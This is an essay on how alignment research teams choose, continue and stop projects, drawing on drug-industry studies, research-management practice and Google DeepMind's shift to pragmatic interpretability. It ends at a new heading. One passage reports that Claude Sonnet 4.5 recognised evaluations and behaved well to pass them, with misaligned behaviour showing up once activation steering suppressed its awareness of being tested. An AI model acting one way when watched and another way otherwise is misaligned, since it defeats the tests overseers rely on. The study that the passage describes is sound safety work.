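*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compares small drug companies with large ones, using 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. The small companies had no product on the market and only one or two drugs in development, so ending a project could mean closing the company.

Their argument starts from a simple rule. A company should begin Phase 2 if

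pX − I ≥ A

where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is what success would be worth, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. Managers may also gain something personally from continuing, such as keeping their job or continuing to use skills that matter only for this drug. If that gain is worth b to them, they will continue whenever

pX − I + b ≥ A

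Suppose success would be worth $600 million, the trial costs $40 million, and the company could sell the drug today for $30 million. The company should run the trial only if the chance of success is at least 70/600, or about 12%. A manager with a personal stake in running it worth $15 million will go ahead at about 9%. Any drug with a chance of success between those two figures is a bad investment for the shareholders. The stake need not be selfish, because the same equation describes a manager who is sincerely too optimistic.

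In large companies, the people running a project also want it to continue, but executives above them choose among many drugs. Those executives have no particular reason to favour any one drug, so they should be more willing to drop the weak ones.

The results fit this account:

| | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase 1 to Phase 2 within two years | 61.4% | 45.3% |
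| Phase 2 patients whose tumours shrank | 6% | 12% |
| Drugs that moved from Phase 2 to Phase 3 within three years | 13.6% | 34.9% |

One alternative explanation is that small companies had worse drugs. That would explain their poor results in Phase 2, but they should then have stopped more drugs after Phase 1, and they stopped fewer. Another is that large companies run trials better because they have more practice. This could explain part of the difference in Phase 2, but not why small companies were so keen to reach Phase 2.

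The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves. They took 75.6% of their drugs into Phase 2, and only one of those 31 drugs went on to Phase 3. Small companies with little cash behaved more like large ones, presumably because they had to convince outside investors to pay for the next trial. Investors may have given more money to companies with especially confident managers, so cash may not be the only cause.

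A small alignment organisation founded to pursue one idea is in a similar position to these companies. If the idea fails, its leaders may lose their funding, their staff and much of the value of their expertise. A generous grant could make this worse because the leaders would no longer need to convince anyone else. A lead in a larger group with four or five projects can close one and still have a team, but may favour a project they proposed.

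### When managers are paid for progress

From the early 2000s, many drug companies tried to raise their output by paying managers for meeting research goals, which often meant moving a certain number of drugs to the next phase. Among 42 of the world's largest drug companies, the share that tied executives' pay to research goals rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. At companies that did this, the goals typically determined about a quarter of executives' variable pay.

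Da Rin and colleagues tested whether this led companies to advance weaker drugs. They compared drugs that a company had invented itself with drugs it had licensed from another firm, usually a start-up. Licensed drugs cost more and are closely inspected before the deal, so managers have less room to push a weak one through. The data cover 3,802 projects between 2006 and 2020. 13.6% of licensed drugs made it from the start of trials to approval, compared with 5.3% of in-house ones.

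This gap had several causes. Companies seem to pick promising drugs to license, for instance. But in Phase 2, the gap came mostly from companies that paid for meeting research goals. The project team then knows much more than its superiors about how good the early evidence is, so it can present a weak drug as a promising one. Short-term bonuses were mainly responsible for the effect, and there was no comparable harm in Phases 1 or 3.

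The gap shows no clear trend before the bonuses were introduced and grew afterwards, which makes it less likely that companies introduced them because their own drugs were already doing badly. Four years after introducing the bonuses, companies also had about one more in-house project than they would otherwise have had, and after nine years about two more, compared with a median of six projects per company.

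A lower success rate does not always mean worse decisions, because a company that tries more risky drugs will fail more often but may still end up with more medicines. The bonus explanation is still persuasive because people inside the industry describe the same thing. Hal Barron, then head of research at GSK, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." Da Rin and colleagues quote an AstraZeneca paper which found that 5 of 28 drugs that failed in Phase 2 for lack of effect had entered it on weak evidence. The paper suggested that teams had moved drugs forward to meet yearly targets.

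Alignment leads may not receive bonuses for keeping projects alive, but they may get staff, computing power or prestige for having many projects. If so, an organisation could encourage the same behaviour without writing it into a contract.

### When the project is late

A sunk cost is money that has been spent and cannot be recovered, so it should not affect whether a project continues. People often find this hard to accept, especially when they made the original decision. In a 1976 laboratory experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw found that people put more money into a failing research project if they had chosen it themselves.

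This is harder to show in real companies, since a project may have received more money because it was better. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, avoided this problem by looking at delays. American companies have to register the date when they expect a trial to finish, so the researchers could compare the expected date with the actual one. Their sample has 11,228 projects that had completed Phase 1 or 2 and met that phase's goals. They could match 9,448 of these to trials in the public register. The average trial finished nearly a year late.

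Companies were more likely to continue with drugs that had been delayed. They stopped 31% of all projects after the completed phase, but a delay one standard deviation longer lowered that chance by about four percentage points. Delays cost money, because staff need paying and patients need care for longer, so a sensible company might, if anything, see a delay as a bad sign.

Guenzel and Liu found no sign that the effect arose because companies learned more from late trials. Delays had no clear relationship with independent ratings of the drugs, expected sales or the number of doses tested. The researchers also looked at delays unrelated to the drug. For example, a hospital may run short of nurses or suitable patients if it takes on several other trials after a company's trial has begun. Delays caused by this kind of crowding had an effect of similar size on the decision to continue.

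A delay had about twice as strong an effect when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial. That difference is only borderline significant, and companies that change their chief executive may be unusual in other ways. But it fits Staw's experiment, and *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) reports a similar pattern in company takeovers. When a buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, stock market movements can raise the final price after both sides have signed. Buyers who happened to pay more as a result were less likely to sell the business later, and the chief executives who had made the purchase accounted for the effect.

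Chief executives whose wealth depended more on the share price also held on to delayed drugs more strongly, perhaps because they feared investors would see a cancellation as bad news. Younger chief executives did not hold on more than older ones, although they have more of a career to protect. So concern for reputation probably explains only part of the behaviour, and some of it may come from not wanting to admit a mistake to themselves.

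When companies held on to delayed projects, they started fewer new ones, particularly for other diseases. But for diseases with few existing treatments, the extra persistence made the drugs more likely to reach patients. The delayed projects had also met their goals, so the study shows that companies treated delayed drugs too favourably, not that the drugs were failures.

### AstraZeneca's five questions

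AstraZeneca tried to solve the problem by changing what managers had to show before a drug could advance. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviews the company's small-molecule drugs from 2005 to 2010. According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), AstraZeneca had been bringing more drugs into late development than the industry average, but more of them were failing there.

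The review led to the "5R" framework, which the company introduced in 2011. Before a drug advances, the team has to consider whether it has:

- the right target, meaning that acting on this part of the body's chemistry should change the disease
- the right tissue, meaning that enough of the drug gets to where it has to work
- the right safety
- the right patients, meaning those most likely to benefit
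- the right commercial potential

The first two questions address the problem Pfizer had found. If a team can show beforehand that its drug reaches the tissue and acts on the target, a failed trial is evidence about the target itself. AstraZeneca also added a sixth R, the right culture, because managers can answer all five questions generously if they want the project to continue.

In 2005–2010, 4% of AstraZeneca's drug candidates made it to the end of Phase 3. BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018) reports that the figure for 2012–2016 was 19%.

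The improvement is large, but the comparison is weak evidence that the five questions caused it. AstraZeneca's own researchers wrote the report. The company started from an unusually bad position, as *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* acknowledges, so some recovery was likely whatever it did. The framework was also part of a major revision of the company's research strategy, and there is no comparison with a similar company that made the other changes without it.

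Timing is another difficulty. Drugs typically take about eight years to complete all three phases, so few could have done so between 2012 and 2016. The later figure presumably combines drugs at different stages, including some that managers selected under the old system.

A company can also raise its success rate by choosing easier projects. BioCentury pointed out that the results covered well-understood targets and conventional types of drug, and said new areas of biology would be a better test. Strict questions about evidence favour ideas that already have evidence behind them. An alignment team that adopted similar questions might waste less effort on poorly prepared experiments, but it could also reject a new approach because nobody has yet done the work needed to answer those questions.

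### Publishing and control of the budget

In *Measuring Competence?* (1994), Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn combined interviews with internal data on research programmes at ten large drug companies. Programmes produced a larger number of important patents at companies that considered scientists' publications and outside reputation when promoting them. They produced fewer at companies where one person decided how to allocate research funds.

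Scientists who want to publish have to keep up with work elsewhere, and outside experts check what they produce. Publishing may also make it easier to stop a failing project, because a scientist who can write it up still has something to show for it. The last point is an inference, but it matters for alignment teams inside companies, where researchers may be unable to publish and so depend more on getting their projects into use.

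Managers at DARPA and ARPA-E each controlled a few programmes in a large agency, whereas someone who allocates a whole company's research money can impose one set of preferences on everything. This may explain why the finding about budgets seems to conflict with DARPA's practice of giving individual managers a lot of authority, and with the evidence that ARPA-E programme directors could overrule reviewers without an obvious loss. The finding also comes from only ten companies, so it is hard to separate the effect of a single decision-maker from other differences between the companies.

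In later work cited by Guedj and Scharfstein, Cockburn and Henderson found that companies with a wider range of research programmes were more likely to get drugs approved. This could be because knowledge from one programme helps another, or because managers with several programmes find it easier to close one.

### Judging a project one has proposed

A lead deciding whether to continue their own project has nearly all the disadvantages these studies describe. They chose the project, they have probably defended it to others, and they may know of no equally good use for their expertise. Interpretability teams have dropped methods they once promoted, so stopping is possible, but an organisation should not rely on its leads being unusually honest with themselves.

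It helps to ignore past effort and compare what each option needs from now on. Suppose a team has spent ten months on a detector for hidden information. Finishing it will take another four months, with a 20% chance that it works. In those four months, the same people could do a different project with a 35% chance of an equally useful result. They should switch, and the same would be true if they had spent only two months on the detector. Past work matters only if it has changed what remains to be done. If the detector needed only one more month, it would make sense to finish it first.

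The lead supplies the 20%, and a lead who wants to continue can easily turn it into 40% without lying. One remedy is to agree before the project starts on a result that would end it, such as failing to catch half of a set of planted lies on the company's current model by June. Drug companies have to set goals this way and still find reasons to continue, so a written goal is only a partial protection, but the lead does at least have to explain why it no longer applies.

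The lead can also share the decision with someone who did not propose the project and has other uses for the people and computing power. The results on chief executives and large companies support this, as does the blunt question that led David Dalrymple to cancel a funding round at ARIA. That person will know less about the details, so the researchers who ran the experiments should present the results directly, including those the lead left out of the summary.

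Organisations also have to avoid stopping good projects. Da Rin and colleagues found that when companies dropped a drug, changing priorities were more likely to be the reason, regardless of the science, if the drug was developed in-house than if it was licensed. Such decisions may have become more common. Xtalks (2026), a trade publication, cites an analysis in which the number of Phase 2 and 3 trials that companies ended early roughly doubled between 2013 and 2023, with more late-stage trials ending for business reasons. A rise in cancellations is therefore poor evidence that managers have become better at judging research.

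Some of the abandoned drugs may have been good. Xtalks also reports that Biossil, a Toronto company, has raised about $70 million and is using AI to look for promising drugs among those that failed their original trials. This is possible only because companies kept records of their tests and the results. An alignment team could likewise store the code, the results and the reason for stopping, so that somebody else can retry the idea when better models are available.

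## Can directing research be separated from managing people?

Much of a manager's work can be handed to someone who does not direct the research, but hiring and performance reviews are hard to separate from the choice of problems. Organisations that want to keep a strong researcher out of full-time management usually try one of two arrangements. One is a dual ladder, which lets scientists rise in pay and rank without managing anyone. The other is a pair, in which one person decides what the team works on and another manages the people. The dual ladder has a disappointing record in industry. Pairs look more promising for alignment research, although most of the evidence comes from interviews and from people who do the job.

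### The dual ladder

In most companies, managers get the highest pay and status, so an ambitious scientist has to become one. Companies began introducing dual ladders around the middle of the twentieth century to change this. One scientist might rise from senior researcher to research fellow while a colleague rises from section head to department head, and the company promises them equal pay and standing at each level.

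It is hard to give a technical ladder the same standing as a managerial one. As Katz, Tushman and Allen (1990) explain in *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders*, people associate the title "department head" with success, but are less sure what to make of "senior researcher". A promoted manager gets more staff, while a promoted scientist gets more freedom and often less influence. Companies also give technical promotions to failed managers, or to good scientists who lack the tact to manage, so other scientists see the technical ladder as a consolation prize.

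Researchers on the technical ladder can stay hands-on, which should keep their judgement current, but they may have little say over what anyone else works on. This loss of influence matters most for research direction.

Allen and Katz (1985), in *The dual ladder*, questioned whether engineers wanted this kind of promotion. They asked staff at nine large American organisations how much they would like to rise as managers, rise on the technical ladder, or work on challenging projects regardless of promotion. Delay (2006), in *Dual Ladder Delusion*, reports that 45.8% of the 2,157 people surveyed preferred the projects, 32.6% management and 21.6% the technical ladder. Accounts of the sample differ. An abstract by Allen and Katz mentions nearly 1,500 people, and teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare mention ten organisations but show almost the same split.

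The preference for interesting projects was stronger among older engineers. They may have learned what they enjoy, or they may have given up hope of promotion. The survey described the projects as "challenging and exciting", and one reader of Delay's post objected that everyone, manager or not, wants an interesting project. Still, the result suggests that a laboratory might keep a strong researcher more easily with good problems than with a new title, as Bell Labs did with Clinton Davisson.

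Katz and colleagues also found that one company had moved many of its best-connected technical people into management. They studied a research and development facility with 345 technical staff. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, staff recorded whom they had talked to about work. Some project supervisors talked unusually often both with colleagues in their department and with experts outside the company. Such people are known as gatekeepers because they bring outside ideas into a team. Five years later, the company had promoted all but one of these supervisors into management.

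Engineers were more likely to rise on the technical ladder if their supervisor had done so. Of the 24 with such a supervisor, 42% rose that way, compared with fewer than 10% of the others. Katz and colleagues worry that this perpetuates isolation, since earlier research found that supervisors who rose on the technical side talked less with the rest of the organisation.

Only 18 engineers in the analysis received technical promotions, so the study provides little evidence about what makes such a promotion work. But those who had talked more with departments such as marketing and manufacturing before their promotion received much better ratings at the end of the five years. They may have had a better idea of what the company needed, or the senior managers who gave the ratings may have known them better.

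### Choosing problems and choosing methods

Lotte Bailyn thought companies misunderstood what kind of freedom researchers want. In *Autonomy in the Industrial R&D Lab* (1984), she distinguished strategic autonomy, the freedom to choose one's problems, from operational autonomy, the freedom to decide how to solve a problem somebody else has set.

She interviewed scientists and engineers at company laboratories in the United States and Britain, and found that managers often gave them the wrong kind of freedom. Recruiters promised newcomers something like academic freedom, and managers then left them without a clear assignment. Later the same managers made them seek approval for small practical decisions. Many would have preferred to be told what the company needed and then left to do it in their own way. One said, "I could do a perfect job and still be a flop", because it had been the wrong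 job to do.

Bailyn suggested that researchers should start with more freedom over methods than over problems, and gain freedom over problems with experience. She thought managers should concentrate on choosing problems. At one laboratory, she asked researchers to rate from 1 to 9 how much of each freedom they had at the time and how much they had when they started there. She also had performance reviews for ten of them.

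| Average rating | Five top performers | Five average performers |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom over problems at the start | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Freedom over methods at the start | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Freedom over problems now | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Freedom over methods now | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The top performers remembered starting with much less choice of problem, as Bailyn's theory would predict. But each group had only five people, recalling events that were sometimes many years old, and managers presumably give more freedom to people who do well. Bailyn called her data "suggestive at best".

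An alignment lead who followed her advice might ask the team to find out whether models conceal mistakes in their code, and let the team design the tests. This would save time for the lead, and the team would probably enjoy it. But the lead would see less of the detail from which researchers learn what works.

Researchers at the laboratory disagreed about what managers should do. Of nine who were more interested in technical work than in management, four thought managers should mainly choose problems. Three thought managers should mainly deal with how the work got done, and most of those three thought an ideal researcher would choose their own problems. Two wanted managers to do little of either. The idea that managers should look after the work while scientists set the direction is therefore old, and some scientists have wanted this arrangement.

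An organisation that completely separates directing research from managing people may lose scientists who want to do both. In another of Bailyn's laboratories, the company had just introduced a technical ladder that rewarded scientific output. Of 16 people she interviewed, only the two most devoted to science were fully satisfied with their careers. Three highly qualified scientists wanted both technical work and real authority. They found the ladder too narrow, saw no openings in management, and expected to leave within a few years.

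### The shortage of supervisors in alignment research

Alignment organisations have a practical reason to separate directing research from managing people, because they have few experienced researchers and many beginners. The best-known evidence comes from MATS, the programme through which Neel Nanda mentors trainees.

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) describes three types of researcher, based on interviews MATS held with 31 people in the field in early 2024. Connectors develop original ideas about which research matters and why. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers know enough to be useful researchers but are best at communication and at managing people and projects.

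At the time, most organisations wanted more Iterators. Few wanted another Connector, since a small organisation usually exists to pursue its founder's ideas. Groups of 10 to 30 people had the greatest need for Amplifiers.

Several of these growing groups would have liked an Amplifier with strong research taste, but told MATS that people with vision and taste seemed to be worse at things like compromise. They decided to hire people who worked well with others and let the existing leaders supply the taste, which effectively pairs the new hires with those leaders. The two qualities may not conflict, however. A group that considers only candidates who are outstanding in one way or the other will see few who are outstanding in both, even if the qualities are unrelated among researchers as a whole.

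Not everyone was ready to separate the roles. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager, and that it was hard to fill because the team wanted someone with research or engineering experience, skill with people, and enthusiasm for its research. One of the report's authors predicted that Anthropic would relax these requirements if the shortage got bad enough, and said that Google DeepMind had already done something similar by having people managers as well as research leads.

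In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people to supervise junior researchers. Each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before supervision gets worse, so organisations tend to hire people who need almost no supervision. They rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust, because a bad hire would use up supervision they cannot spare. Interviewees also said research taste was the hardest skill to develop.

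The supply of beginners is large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026.

Teichman describes his findings as a synthesis of impressions, and MATS chose which organisations to approach. MATS also trains researchers and employs research managers, so it has a stake in what people think the field lacks. The interviews are good evidence of what employers believe, but they don't show which part of supervision is scarce.

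How much it would help to pair a senior researcher with a people manager depends largely on what kind of supervision juniors need. Suppose the senior researcher has six hours a week for supervision, and each junior needs half an hour of research advice and an hour of help with planning, writing and personal difficulties. The senior researcher can supervise four people. If a people manager takes over the hour of other help, the same six hours could cover twelve. The real gain would be smaller, because the senior researcher also needs time outside meetings to think about each project. If the juniors mainly need research advice, a people manager would hardly increase the number.

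### What a MATS research manager does

MATS roughly separates directing research from managing people. A former staff member explains in *What I like about MATS and research management* that a trainee and mentor by default meet for 30 minutes a week and talk only about the research, covering what has happened since the last meeting and what to do next. A research manager helps with everything else, such as keeping to goals, resolving conflicts, applying for jobs, and sleeping better.

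*About my Job* is a MATS research manager's account of a typical week. The manager, who started in 2025 after ten years in financial technology, met each trainee for half an hour and spent about another hour on follow-up work, such as commenting on drafts. They also prepared trainees for mentor meetings by discussing what the trainees were unsure about and what advice they needed. The manager found that deep technical knowledge wasn't always necessary, because simple questions about priorities can help a trainee. But a research manager does need a broad understanding of the field.

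Managing people overlaps with directing research. The same manager tried to challenge trainees' plans and conclusions, and warned that too much encouragement and too little criticism early on can lead someone to run uninformative experiments. The manager also sometimes advised on whether a direction was worth pursuing. When asked to divide 15 points among the skills of the job, the manager gave six to managing people and four to supervising research.

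Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, reports that trainees on average think they get 18% more done because of research management. For a manager with six trainees, that adds up to 6 × 0.18 = 1.08, or about the output of one extra trainee. Filan thinks it is plausible, though not obvious, that the figure can be taken at face value. Trainees can't know how much they would have done without the help, and they may feel grateful to the person who gave it. The figure measures how much they got done, not whether they worked on the right problem.

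Research managers may also learn something about choosing problems. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, whose author managed six groups on another fellowship, argues that a researcher in this role can see in three months how five teams succeed or fail, which would take more than a year as a member of each team in turn. The author acknowledges that a researcher who takes such a job makes no progress on their own research in the meantime. Nanda learns in much the same way from mentoring several projects.

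The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) divides the work differently. Its *Open Position* advertised for a research manager to support affiliated researchers who have no line manager and do conceptual work on preventing suffering on a vast scale. The manager would be their main source of regular support, so there may be no mentor to catch a bad idea that the manager misses. CLR wanted someone who knew enough to engage usefully with the work, but did not require deep experience of it.

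### Does a research manager need to be a strong researcher?

In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote that a great research manager often does not need to be a great researcher, and suggested that project managers, people managers and executive coaches could all do the job very well. This seems hard to reconcile with the rise in patents when experienced inventors took over teams at a manufacturing firm.

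The claims are mostly about different jobs. Haegele and colleagues attribute that rise mainly to teaching, which at MATS is the mentor's job. A trainee whose research manager has never published a paper can still learn from an experienced mentor.

The claims also involve different levels of experience. 80,000 Hours says that research managers need some familiarity with AI safety research but do not need to be great at it. A manager with a few years of ordinary research experience would meet that standard. The patent results do not show that this manager would do badly, because they compare highly experienced inventors with managers who have no such experience.

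People at MATS set different minimums for the technical background a research manager needs. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, asks for two to five years' experience in any combination of areas including project management, people management, policy and technical research. But Filan, who has done doctoral research in AI, and two other research managers write that nobody can do the job just by being friendly and supportive, without any technical background.

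80,000 Hours' claim also has less evidence behind it than it may seem to. 80,000 Hours based its article on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, and said other leaders in the field had told it similar things. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* repeats the claim without new evidence, and Kidd gave feedback on that review too. Kidd's opinion deserves some weight because he has seen many research managers at work, but it is about a job in which somebody else normally directs the research.

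Confusion over the job title "research manager" could lead a company that needs someone to judge experiments to hire an excellent coach who can't judge them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives research managers as an example of senior researchers who could mentor juniors, but then says that research managers need not be great researchers.

MATS could test how much research experience matters in the supporting role. Some mentors have several trainees, whom MATS could assign at random to research managers with and without a research background. Independent researchers could rate the trainees' projects without knowing who had managed them. If directing research can be separated from managing people, the two groups' ratings should be about the same. Nobody appears to have published a comparison like this.

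### How people managers affect direction anyway

The main objection to separating the roles is that someone who hires and evaluates researchers affects what they work on, even without choosing their projects. One of the scientists Bailyn interviewed complained that managers may tell researchers to carry on, then write in the annual review that they are "not working on a bread and butter project". A researcher who gets such a review will probably choose a safer project next year, whatever the research lead wants.

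Hiring can have an even longer effect. If a people manager prefers candidates who finish things quickly, the team will gradually fill up with people who like short projects. The lead can still propose a three-year theoretical question, but may find that nobody on the team wants to work on it or knows how. Moving a researcher to another team also changes what they work on, and the effects can last. At the multinational company Minni studied, the gains from moving workers into suitable jobs outlasted the managers' time there.

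MATS steers research by choosing people. It supports about 300 trainees a year, who work on problems in their mentors' areas. In *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, MATS calls deciding which mentors to support "one of the most consequential decisions we make". If it chose ten interpretability mentors over ten who study the monitoring of AI systems, dozens of trainees would work on different problems, even though MATS would not have assigned those problems itself.

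MATS research managers are weak evidence of what would happen if a company separated directing research from managing people. They advise trainees who stay for months, and they do not set salaries for a permanent team. They can therefore leave direction to the mentor more easily than a people manager who decides pay and promotion.

A sensible division would give the people manager the regular meetings, coaching, project planning and most of the administration. The research lead would help choose new researchers and would write the part of each performance review that judges the research. These tasks take some of the time the split was meant to save, but otherwise the lead would be directing a team that someone else had selected and rewarded for different work.

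Katz and Allen (1981), in *Project performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, studied almost 100 teams with two bosses in ten organisations to see how performance varied with each boss's relative influence. An alignment team that splits the role between a research lead and a people manager should settle in advance who decides what when the two disagree. If the lead tells a researcher to try a risky idea and the people manager says to finish the paper, the researcher will probably listen to whoever decides their pay.

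## What has happened when alignment researchers became leads?

Few alignment researchers have written about what happened to their work after they became leads, and those who have are a biased sample. People who write publicly about changing direction usually think the change was good, while leads whose teams lost direction or broke up have little reason to write about it. The best-documented cases are the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both wanted to explain neural networks completely, and both have since turned to problems where they can learn much sooner whether their work is helping. John Schulman, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike each led alignment research at OpenAI and then left, for quite different reasons.

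### Nanda takes over a team

Neel Nanda became a lead because of an unexpected vacancy. He told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he had not known whether he would be good at the job, and that people should accept such offers if little can go wrong. He was 26 at the time of the interview and had worked on interpretability for about four years. He thinks people who join a small, fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members, for reasons "not actually that related to how good you are".

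If he is right, seniority is an especially weak sign of research taste in a young field, where a lead may have started only a few years before the people they direct. But Nanda had mentored about 50 people by then, so he had more experience judging research than four years might suggest.

Becoming a lead did not immediately push him towards work with quick payoffs. His team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method it hoped would make the inside of any language model readable.

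### What sparse autoencoders were supposed to do

A neural network's units, called neurons, turn text into long lists of numbers called activations. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, though early researchers had hoped that each would stand for only one. The most famous example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept across several neurons, so that the concepts overlap.

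A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them again. In its simplest form, it takes a list of activations x and calculates:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Here f is a much longer list than x, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from f. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

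The first part is large when the rebuilt activations are wrong. The second is large when many entries of f are active at once, and λ sets its weight. If the method works, only a few entries are active for any piece of text, and each stands for one recognisable concept. For example, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an entry that responded to the idea of uniqueness in many languages.

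Nanda's team at first judged its autoencoders by how well they rebuilt the activations while keeping most entries of f at zero. One common measure is the share of the model's performance that remains when researchers replace its real activations with the rebuilt ones. Suppose a model's average prediction error is 3.0 normally, 8.0 with one layer blanked out, and 3.5 with that layer's activations rebuilt. The autoencoder has then recovered 4.5 of the 5 lost points, or 90%.

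A better design might recover 92%, but nobody knew what that would let them do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Nanda (2025) said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

He learned more when the team began testing what the method was good for. The team had predicted that a detector built from a few readable concepts would work better on unfamiliar data than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. This prediction was mostly wrong. Autoencoders also did poorly at helping remove specific knowledge from a model. The team published its negative results in March 2025 and cut back its work on the method.

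According to Nanda, sparse autoencoders are very useful when researchers don't know what is happening in a model and need ideas about where to look, but they do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. So the tests gave the team a good reason to stop treating the autoencoder as a general solution, but were much weaker evidence about whether some other method could explain a network completely.

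### The December 2025 statement

According to Wiblin's summary in September 2025, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of interpretability was "probably dead". On 1 December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had changed direction over the previous year. It would now work directly on problems it considered essential to making very capable AI go well, choosing those where interpretability researchers had an advantage over others.

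Eight people signed the statement: Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Bilal Chughtai, Callum McDougall, János Kramár and Lewis Smith.

Their main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none at all. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. A team under Jack Lindsey at Anthropic then compared the model's activations on prompts that told it that it was in a test with those on prompts that told it that it was talking to a real user. In simplified form, the researchers calculated a difference and subtracted some multiple k of it while the model was working:

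v = a(test) − a(real user)

new activations = old activations − kv

The model now seemed less aware that it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Subtracting v may have had other effects, so the model might not have misbehaved 8% of the time outside a test. But the company learned that its reassuring result was wrong.

Nanda concluded from this that the researchers had needed only a very simple calculation, not a detailed account of how the model worked. He also concluded that they could not have done the experiment a year earlier, because models were not yet good enough at spotting tests. More capable models had given interpretability researchers real examples of the behaviour they worried about, so they no longer had to guess which methods might eventually help.

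The statement also described how the team would now choose and check its projects. Researchers start from a distant goal, which they call a North Star, such as making sure that future models do not realise they are in a test. They then look for a proxy task that they can measure today and that should track progress towards the goal. Success on a good proxy would make them believe they were closer to the goal, a standard that the reconstruction score for autoencoders had not met.

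Some projects can still begin with curiosity. Members of Nanda's team had been reading records of Gemini 3's training, which contained plenty of strange behaviour, to see what they could find. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends limiting the time spent on this kind of exploration and trying the simplest methods before inventing new ones. The team aims to stop after two weeks and look for a task that can show whether it has found anything true and useful. If it can't find one, it tries something else.

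This partly addresses the problem that keeps weak drug projects alive, because the team agrees on a review before anyone has spent months on the idea. But some good questions take longer, and one that needs three months to show any sign of an answer would fail about six such reviews before then.

### The objections

The most serious objection in the comments on the statement was that this way of choosing problems would rule out great discoveries. One commenter argued that important scientific advances often come from open-ended curiosity, and that people usually can't predict how they will help. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. The commenter thought much of the field now aimed only for small reductions in risk, and that new researchers might give up on understanding intelligence without knowing it had been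 a goal.

Others replied that most progress comes in small steps. One did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought many partial measures could reduce the risk a lot, while a search for a completely new approach might waste time. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that people were now worried about, so it was not a safe guide to what was worth doing.

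This disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is. If several partial safeguards will be enough, a lead is right to fund ten modest projects with clear tests. But if alignment requires a deep theory, all ten could succeed without addressing the main problem. Results from sparse autoencoders cannot settle which view is right, so a lead has to rely on judgement.

*What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* makes a related objection. Full understanding could in principle support a guarantee, for example that an AI system is honestly reporting what it believes. It is harder to see what comparable benefit the pragmatic approach could offer. Nanda answered in his talk that interpretability would not solve safety by itself but could help other kinds of safety work in many ways.

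Another critic argues in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* that researchers will gradually pursue measurable results instead of understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, and researchers who do it must now compete with people who only study what the model writes. Only projects that beat this competition on some score will survive, even if other projects taught researchers more. Nanda's team might accept part of this, since it openly prefers simple methods whenever they work. The objection is strongest when the score is a poor guide to the goal, and the team's experience in 2024 shows how long researchers can chase such a score.

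One commenter had the opposite complaint, that the change came far too late. The commenter had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and blamed the field's long commitment to it on "genius worship", naming Chris Olah. They also thanked Nanda for the statement and added that "most people pivot quietly".

Some experienced researchers kept the old goal. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between the positions of Nanda and Leo Gao, who published an *Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, and tries to combine them. Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the early image networks and is now at the company Goodfire, goes further. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation from the start, which would mean that researchers spent years building tools for a problem that did not exist.

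Cammarata once found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image network, which he blames on flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary improvements to the design, he could easily interpret at least 99% of the neurons in that layer. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main function if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model were interpretable.

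He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron that detects both "diy" and "do it yourself" could be counted as having one job or two. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also far from knowing how billions of connections between neurons produce a lie. But Nanda's team gave up on full understanding partly because the best available method gave disappointing results, and Cammarata offers a reason that method might have been a bad test.

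### Anthropic's team follows a year later

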